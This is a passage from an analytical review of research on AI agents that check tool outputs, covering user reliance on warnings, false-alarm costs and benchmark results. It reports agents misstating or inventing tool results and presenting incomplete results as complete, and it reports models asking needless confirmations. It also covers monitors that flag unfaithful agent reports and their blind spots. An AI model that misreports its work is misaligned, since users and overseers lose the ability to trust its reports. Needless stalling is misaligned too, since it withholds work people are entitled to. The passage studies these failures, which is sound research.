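If agents stated the basis for their reports, that would prevent many of these errors, even though most of them don't involve a conflict between two tool returns. In the plugin case, the agent could have reported that the isolated test passed but that it had not checked startup in the real program. Yang, He and colleagues recommend reports of this kind, but say that nobody has yet tested how such reports affect readers' decisions.

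### How people respond to doubt in an answer

No published trial appears to have measured which outputs people follow when they work with agents trained to flag conflicts. The case for such training rests on the inference that users will follow fewer wrong outputs if trained agents flag wrong outputs much more often than right ones, and if users check or reject flagged outputs without becoming careless about the rest. Experiments with chatbots provide some evidence about how users behave, but not about agents' reports.

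The closest evidence on visible conflicts comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In its experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot. The team varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources worked as a good warning should, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones.

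Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when the explanation was consistent or absent. This resembles a report telling the manager that the database counted 2,400 orders but returned only 1,000. In both cases, the reader can see the conflict and doesn't have to trust a confidence score.

But the inconsistencies arose naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers rather than being assigned at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether a visible conflict would make people less likely to accept right answers too.

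Detailed reports call for caution because explanations can increase users' reliance on wrong answers. Suppose the database had returned a wrong count of 1,000, matching the truncated table. An agent that described this check would give the manager a plausible explanation for a wrong total. Based on Kim and colleagues' findings, the manager would probably rely on that total more.

The wording of a warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work in which a chatbot's "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty" did.

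Their own experiment tested graphic displays of uncertainty. In it, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions after seeing prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web. The table shows the team's estimates of how often people's final answer agreed with the model's.

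| Display | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays reduced agreement with wrong answers or improved accuracy, and shading on words increased agreement overall. The single score and the step-by-step scores made people less confident in their own answers but no better at rejecting errors. This resembles the behavior of the agents that sounded unsure of a count and reported it anyway.

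The displays may have failed because the scores were poor. They came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues point out that such scores are often high even when the answer is wrong. The team kept these flaws on purpose, to match current practice. The experiment is evidence against vague or inaccurate signals of uncertainty, but it provides little evidence about specific and accurate ones, such as a report of 1,400 missing orders.

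To score agents, Yang, He and colleagues propose keeping the work fixed and comparing three versions of the report, one that overstates the result, one that describes it faithfully and one that hedges everything. A direct trial could give human readers the same three versions. If half of the underlying results were wrong, researchers could measure whether the faithful version led readers to accept fewer wrong results without also accepting fewer right ones.

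### What a missing warning is worth

When an agent flags some outputs, users also learn something from the ones it doesn't flag. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and it flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

A flagged output is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the flags are useful. But the agent does not flag 40 of the 100 errors, and a user who believed that it flags every problem would assume those 40 outputs were correct.

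The assumed rates are realistic for a strong model that checks someone else's report. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the record of each session and asked it to find unfaithful claims in the agents' reports. They compared a one-sentence request with FaithDetector, a method based on the error types they had found. About a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims flagged | Flagged claims that were unfaithful | Unflagged claims that were unfaithful |
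|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 59.7% | 4.2% | 78.8% | 9.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 90.9% | 3.3% |

Neither method can detect a false value that a tool returned and the report repeats accurately. The monitor that compared answers with the rows an agent had received has the same limitation.

Whether flags reduce overtrust depends on how users change their own checking. Suppose the manager used to check a random 20% of the agent's figures and recognized every error among them. The manager then caught 20 of every 100 wrong figures and accepted 80. If the manager now checks only flagged figures, and the agent flags 60% of the wrong ones, the manager accepts 40 wrong figures and has fewer to check (105 per 1,000 instead of 200). But if the agent flags only 4% of wrong figures, close to the rate at which agents warned in the tests with search and code tools, the manager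 accepts 96, so the flags increase overtrust even if every one of them is correct.

Suppose a user checked a share *u* of outputs before the agent began flagging them, and the agent flags a share *d* of the wrong ones. If the user switches to checking only flagged outputs, the share of errors they accept changes from 1 − *u* to 1 − *d*, which is an improvement only if *d* is greater than *u*. If they check every flagged output and still check a share *u* of the rest, they accept (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*) of the errors, or 32% when *u* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6.

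Some evidence suggests that people take the absence of a warning as a sign of reliability. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that readers take plain statements without words such as "maybe" as confident assertions. In the medical experiment, people who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores. They also searched the web less often (24.7% against 34.2%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without leaving the page. The scores did not make people more accurate.

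That result concerns the display as a whole. The team did not test whether people skipped checks specifically when a step had a low uncertainty score, and the other two displays did not significantly reduce clicks or searches. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite older research on automation in which people checked an aid less closely as they came to trust it. An agent whose flags have proved reliable could therefore make its user less alert to the errors it misses. For agents that work with tools, many of those missed errors would involve partial data.

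### When warnings come too often

An agent can miss fewer errors by flagging more freely, but each flag is then less likely to mark a real error. If the agent in the example flagged 30% of correct outputs instead of 5%, it would produce 330 flags per 1,000 outputs, and only 18% of them would mark an error. The user would have to investigate 5.5 flags on average to find one wrong output, compared with 1.75 before. A busy user might reasonably stop investigating flags, and would then accept all 100 errors.

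None of these experiments varied the rate of false alarms, so the evidence that people come to ignore frequent flags is indirect. The most familiar example is the standing notice on chatbot pages that the model can make mistakes. The notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers despite it. They also mention an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced overtrust, so general warnings may have some effect, at least on people who have not seen them many times.

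The experiments on feedback suggest how users might learn to disregard flags. Jones and colleagues found that people discounted a bad adviser once they could see that it had been wrong. A user who investigates a false alarm gets this feedback at once, because the output turns out to be fine, but a user who accepts an unflagged error usually gets none. Over time, the user would see many of the agent's false alarms but few of its missed errors, and could come to trust its warnings too little and rely too much on outputs it hasn't flagged.

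Developers also have a reason to train agents not to give warnings. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reports that human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, correct or not, and that reward models tend to score certainty above accuracy. If developers judge an agent's reports by such ratings, even accurate warnings could lower its score.

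## Whether checking lowers success on ordinary tasks

Most tool outputs are correct, and checking a correct output can't improve it. If an agent trained to check outputs completes fewer ordinary tasks as a result, its users may lose more than they gain from the errors it catches. Developers who judge agents by completed tasks would then have good reason not to train them to check.

### What a check can cost

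Suppose the northern region really did have exactly 1,000 orders in the third quarter, so the sales table is complete. A suspicious agent could still serve the manager badly in four ways:

- It could reject the correct table and report a guess in place of the true total.
- It could abandon the task, or hand it back by asking the manager something that a count would have answered.
- It could use up its permitted steps, or fill its context with the results of checks, before it reaches a total.
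- It could report the right total, but only after extra minutes and extra paid model calls.

A success rate lumps together wrong rejections, needless refusals and exhausted limits, and it leaves out time and money altogether.

### How completion scores count a refusal

A success rate also counts some good behaviour as failure. In the original sales query, an agent that says it could not get the full total scores zero, the same as an agent that reports $410,000, because neither gives $984,000.

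Suppose two agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and in 50 of them a tool has a fault that neither agent can work around. The first agent never refuses a task. It completes 900 and gives wrong answers to the other 100, including all 50 with a fault. The second agent does the same, except that it refuses 40 of the faulty tasks and mistakenly refuses 10 that it would have completed. It scores 89%, compared with the first agent's 90%, but gives 60 wrong answers instead of 100. If a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, the second agent is more useful.

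Some benchmarks do not let an agent refuse a task. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) runs some of its tests in WebShop, a simulated online shop where a session can end only with a purchase, even if the agent concludes that no product fits the request. AgentAbstain avoids this problem by pairing each task that an agent should refuse with one that it should complete.

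### Correct results that agents reject

The most direct measurements of these drawbacks come from procedures that developers add around an agent, not from training. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 31 mathematics problems with correct and with altered tool results. In the altered runs, a hidden program replaced at most one result with a plausible wrong one, such as one root of an equation that has two.

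The agents worked under four policies. The first had no checking step. Under the second, the harness returned every first answer with an instruction to review the reasoning and tool use before resubmitting. The other two policies made checking optional. The agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, or use a tool that tested the result by a different mathematical method, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

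The table gives accuracy, with 95% intervals for the altered runs. The last column gives the share of runs with correct results where the agent still flagged a result as wrong. This share was the same for both models.

| Policy | Haiku, correct results | Haiku, altered results | Sonnet, correct results | Sonnet, altered results | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 72.4% (55.2–86.2) | 100% | 81.5% (66.7–96.3) | – |
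| Required review | 100% | 100% (87.7–100) | 100% | 100% (87.2–100) | 3.2% |
| Optional reviewer | 96.7% | 79.3% (65.5–93.1) | 100% | 80.0% (64.0–96.0) | 0% |
| Optional second method | 96.6% | 79.3% (65.5–93.1) | 100% | 84.6% (69.2–96.2) | 0% |

With the required review, the models recovered in every altered run and lost no accuracy when the tools worked. Each model flagged one correct result in 31 runs but still submitted the right answer. Haiku scored lower on correct results under two policies, because of one wrong answer in each. It flagged no correct results under either policy, so false alarms probably don't explain the errors.

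Samples this small can't rule out that checking lowers success on ordinary tasks. One false alarm in 31 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and a perfect score on 31 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%.

Optional checks helped less mainly because the agents often didn't make them. In altered runs, agents checked 91% of the time under the required review, 69% with the optional reviewer and 75% with the optional second method. They seldom used the optional reviewer (7 of 54 runs) or the optional second method (19 of 55), and mostly checked by recalculating themselves. Under the two optional policies, agents reached the right answer in 76 of the 78 runs where they checked in some way and in 12 of the 31 where they didn't. The agents chose when to check, so part of this difference may be because they checked the errors that were easiest to spot.

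The conditions also favored checking. The fault never recurred, so the 11 agents that simply repeated the altered call under the required review received the true value. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi add that the problems were easy enough to work out mentally. A false alarm does little harm on such problems, because the agent recalculates and gets the same answer. It does more harm when the agent has nothing reliable to fall back on, as with Yang and colleagues' compare prompt, which lowered accuracy in search.

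### Corrections that break a working run

Some procedures replace an action before the agent can carry it out, so a false alarm can directly turn a success into a failure. In *TwinCheck*, Dai and Huang (2026) counted both these harms and the failures that their procedure turned into successes. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

They consider replacing an action only when the record of the run contains specific evidence of a mistake. For example, the agent may be about to undo an action that has just succeeded, even though the user never asked it to. The same model then generates an alternative action and compares it with the original in both orders, since models can favour whichever option they read first. To isolate the effect of the replacements, the team replayed the agent's recorded actions exactly until the first one.

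Success rose from 45.3% to 58.5% on 159 tasks, a gain of 13.2 points (95% interval 8.2 to 18.8). On an expanded set of 320 tasks, the procedure turned 37 failures into successes and caused no new failures.

All 37 rescues came from deleting the same command, which releases a car's brake pedal. In one of them, the user asks the agent to start the engine to check the fuel. The agent presses the brake, starts the engine and then tries to release the brake, but the benchmark's reference solution leaves the pedal pressed. Dai and Huang point out that releasing the brake isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary terms. The gain is real by the benchmark's rules, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of mistake.

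The absence of harm is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 71 of the procedure's replacements were in runs that would otherwise have failed. The experiment therefore never tested what happens when the procedure alters a run that would have succeeded. The model that compared the actions approved every replacement it evaluated, so removing it would not have changed any decisions.

A follow-up with more varied repairs did produce harm. A model proposed 195 repairs across 361 tasks, and the team tried every one. The repairs turned 16 failures into successes but also 10 successes into failures, for a net gain of six. A stricter selection rule accepted 83 of the repairs, kept nine of the 16 improvements and avoided all 10 losses. The rule would probably do less well on new tasks, because the team had already used these tasks during development and refined the rule after studying its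 failures.

### Checks that raise ordinary success

A checker can reject many actions and still raise success if the agent gets another try. Oh, Heo and colleagues built BlackSwan to catch an agent's mistakes before they take effect. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as sending a payment, it first states what the action should achieve and lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. It then looks for evidence, using queries that change nothing. If the evidence confirms any of these doubts, the agent drafts a new action.

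Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. It would miss this error if it checked only whether it had the necessary information, but considering how the charge could be wrong would give it a reason to read the messages.

The main test used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications with 457 functions. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B completed tasks from AppWorld's harder set of 417, with and without its reasoning mode.

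| Set-up | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Written lessons from training tasks (ACE) | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| Check that the action's conditions hold (ACCORD) | 69.8% | 55.0% |
| Search for evidence against the action (BlackSwan) | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BlackSwan beat the strongest alternative by 14.9 points with reasoning and 25.2 points without it. The strongest alternative without reasoning was ACE, which gives advice in advance and doesn't check actions. Compared with no checking, BlackSwan gained 26.3 points with reasoning and 33.5 points without it.

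These count as ordinary tasks because the researchers did not corrupt the tools. The agent makes many mistakes of its own, and checking catches some of them. Checking could add little where the agent made few mistakes. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, success rose only from 98.8% to 99.5%.

BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, but a rejection rarely stopped the work. The agent redrafts a rejected action at most three times, then runs the last draft even if doubts remain. Doubts that the evidence can't settle don't block an action either. This design avoids needless refusals but lets some suspect actions through.

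Not every checker helped. ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an action's conditions hold, did worse than no checking with two of the four models tested. On AppWorld's standard tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 14.9% with it and 23.2% without it, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 82.1% and 83.9%. The comparison may be unfair to ACCORD, because Oh and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description. (The 69.8% in the table is the figure its developers reported, and the rebuilt version reached 63.5%.)

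The order of the steps also seems to matter. In a separate comparison without reasoning, BlackSwan completed 81.6% of the harder tasks when the agent wrote down its doubts before looking for evidence, and 72.7% when it formed them while searching. An agent that forms doubts as it searches may raise only the ones it can easily dismiss.

BlackSwan shows that checking need not lower success on ordinary tasks. But it relies on the tools to return correct information about the dinner guests or the account balance, so it doesn't test whether an agent can resist a false output. Its checking is also an added procedure, so a model trained to check on its own might do better or worse.

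### Time, money and step limits

With three of the models, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many of the harder tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. At the lowest of these increases, each completed task cost about the same as without checking or less, while at the highest it cost at least four times as much. ACCORD cost 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as no checking, without a consistent gain in success.

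Dai and Huang's procedure uses far less computation than the monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* because it seldom intervenes. It made 71 replacements in 3,665 decisions, and each comparison took about 9 seconds and 3,500 tokens. The monitor added more than six model calls per run.

Extra steps can also cause failures in environments that limit the number of steps. Agents in WebShop had at most 50 steps per task. An agent that adds a one-step check to each step of a 30-step task needs 60 steps, so it runs out before finishing even if it makes no mistakes. Checks also fill the context. BlackSwan's harness shortens the oldest tool outputs when the context gets too long, and an agent that needs one of them in full has to fetch it again.

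Training doesn't have to increase the number of tool calls. After Chen, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with noisy tools, it made fewer calls on noisy retail tasks than before.

### Asking the user too often

An agent can also avoid responsibility for a doubtful result by asking the user to confirm it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI tracks replies in which the model seeks needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. Another model labelled the last reply in each conversation. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for this failure and two opposite ones.

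| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for needless confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Misstates tool outputs or invents results from tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |

In the sampled conversations, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about 12 times as often as it asked a needless question. Needless questions may be more common in agents, because many chat replies involve no tools and leave nothing to confirm. The sample also excluded programming agents and business accounts.

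From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, needless questions fell by 61% while misstated tool results tripled. Two models are too few to establish that one change caused the other, but other evidence also suggests that asking less has drawbacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in a test on health conversations. It gave more precise answers when it had enough information, but was worse at asking when information might be missing. Training an agent to ask fewer questions may therefore reduce useful questions as well as needless ones.

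OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation before acting on a computer. Developers can adjust this policy without retraining the model, for example to require confirmation before a bank transfer but not before drafting an email.

### What training did to performance without faults

The next table shows how models trained with the methods already described performed on tests without deliberately added tool faults. Where a study included a similar training run without the method's distinctive component, the table compares against that run, because ordinary training also improves a model.

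| Study | What training added | Compared with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Reward for diagnosing and repairing bad calls | No training | +4.5 (Qwen3-4B), +2.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Hu and colleagues | Recoveries from the agent's own mistakes | Successful runs | +10.7 |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Critiques of proposed actions | Successful runs without critiques | +2.4 (retail, Qwen3-8B) |
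| Chen, Cai and colleagues | Noisy tools and difficult users | Training without noise | +1.8 (Qwen3-32B), +1.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | New attempts after faulty calls | Ordinary GRPO | +4.0 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | Loud and silent tool faults | No training | +0.2 (Qwen3-4B), −1.5 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Yang and colleagues | Preference for resisting doctored search results (DPO) | No training | −1.7 (Qwen3-30B), −0.7 (GPT-OSS-20B), −0.2 (Gemma-4-31B) |

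The table leaves out PALADIN, because its completion rates come from a test of recovery from tool failures.

Most of the changes are positive. The largest gains come from training agents to repair their own mistakes, which occur whether or not the tools work. Only one study in the table trained solely on plausible but wrong tool outputs. It is also the only one in which every model lost accuracy, though the losses are small and all three intervals include zero.

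Some of the results already described were much worse than those in the table. Saeidi and colleagues' Qwen3-4B lost 13.5 points on unfamiliar airline tasks when it worked without its critic. Among Yang and colleagues' other methods, fine-tuning, with or without recoveries, lowered accuracy by 1 to 11 points, and on-policy distillation lowered it by 20 to 35.

### How common faults must be for checking to pay

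A small loss on ordinary tasks can outweigh a larger gain on faulty ones, because ordinary tasks are more common. Suppose a method lowers accuracy by *L* points when returns are correct and raises it by *G* points when they are faulty. If a share *f* of tasks involves a faulty return, the method pays when

*fG* > (1 − *f*)*L*, or equivalently *f* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

The next table applies this to results from Yang and colleagues. The gains are simple differences between average adoption rates, so they differ slightly from the matched estimates given earlier.

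| Method | Loss with correct returns | Fall in adoption with corrupted returns | Break-even share of faulty returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Qwen3-30B, search | 1.7 | 4.7 | 27% |
| Compare prompt, search | 3.3 | 7.8 | 30% |
| Compare prompt, sub-agent | 4.4 | 9.7 | 31% |
| Disclose prompt, search | 0.9 | 3.4 | 21% |
| Verify prompt, search | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0% |

If 5% of searches returned a plausible wrong answer, DPO would lose about 1.6 points on the correct results and gain about 0.2 on the wrong ones, a net loss of 1.4 points. The verify prompt would produce a net gain at any fault rate, not counting its extra tool calls.

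The calculation assumes that every avoided adoption becomes a right answer, but an agent that rejects a doctored result may give another wrong answer or none at all. If only half of the avoided adoptions became right answers, the break-even rate for DPO would rise from 27% to 42%.

It also assumes that gaining a right answer does as much good as losing one does harm. If a wrong answer that enters the accounts does ten times as much harm as a missed right answer, DPO would be worth using at fault rates above about 3.5%.

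The measurements are also imprecise. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, DPO loses 4.5 points and gains 0.6, so it breaks even at a fault rate of 88%. At the favourable end, it causes no loss and helps at any fault rate.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' larger model lost 1.5 points without faults and gained 4.1 with them, which again gives a break-even rate of 27%. These are changes in completed tasks, so the calculation doesn't need to assume that an avoided error becomes a success. However, the 27% is a share of tasks done in an environment where 40% of calls could go wrong, not a share of individual returns.

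No study has measured how often real tools return plausible wrong values in everyday use. The rate seems unlikely to exceed 27% for a well-maintained database, but it plausibly could for web searches on a subject where many sites repeat the same mistake.

### False alarms over many steps

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to raise a false alarm. If it has an independent 2% chance of suspecting a correct tool output at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

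| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

Faults also accumulate over the steps of a task. If 1% of returns are wrong, 18% of 20-step tasks contain at least one wrong return. A check with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in a third of 20-step tasks, but could protect only the 18% that contain a wrong return.

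A false alarm doesn't always make a task fail. If 2% of steps raise a false alarm and one false alarm in ten ruins the task, about 4% of 20-step tasks fail as a result, compared with 33% if every false alarm ruined the task. Saeidi and colleagues' trained critic raised many false alarms, yet the agent's average success fell by only about a point. The agent's response to an alarm matters more than the number of alarms, because repeating a query takes only a few seconds but giving up fails the task.

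In practice, false alarms may also cluster. An agent that always distrusts one service would raise false alarms in fewer tasks than the table suggests, but repeatedly in each of those tasks.

### Checking only some steps

An agent can avoid much of this cost by checking only where a mistake would be expensive or where it has reason to doubt a result. Suppose a check costs $0.05, leads the agent to fix 80% of wrong results, and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct ones, each wasting $10 of someone's time. If 1% of results are wrong, the check costs about $0.25 on average, including false alarms. It prevents 0.8% of tasks from going wrong, so it is worth running when a wrong answer would cost more than about $31, as an error in quarterly accounts easily would.

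Having reason to doubt the output changes the result even more. If half of all tables with exactly 1,000 rows have turned out to be incomplete, the same check is worth running on such a table when a wrong answer would cost more than about $0.38.

Developers can often judge the stakes in advance because they know which tools send money or delete files. BlackSwan checks actions that change something but not those that only read. Dai and Huang describe two similar systems. SABER also concentrates on actions that change something, and *Verify What Matters* gives priority to steps where an error would do the most harm downstream.

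A rule limited to such actions would miss the sales query, where the agent only reads data and reports a number. The harness could treat the final report as an action that also needs a check. Before the agent ends a task, BlackSwan similarly checks which parts of the request are still undone. It rejected the attempt to end the task in 20.7% of the tasks that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, though some of the 2.9% may have succeeded because of the rejection.

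Doubt is harder to use as a trigger, because the agent may not doubt an output when it should. With optional checks, the Claude models left 31 of 109 altered runs unchecked and got 19 of those wrong. Fixed rules don't depend on the agent's judgement, but they catch only the patterns their designers anticipated. Dai and Huang's rules led to a replacement in 42% of the runs that would have failed. A truncated table may contain nothing that would make the agent doubt it or trigger a rule. A developer who can't accept a wrong total should therefore require the count every time and save optional checks for steps where a missed error would do little harm.
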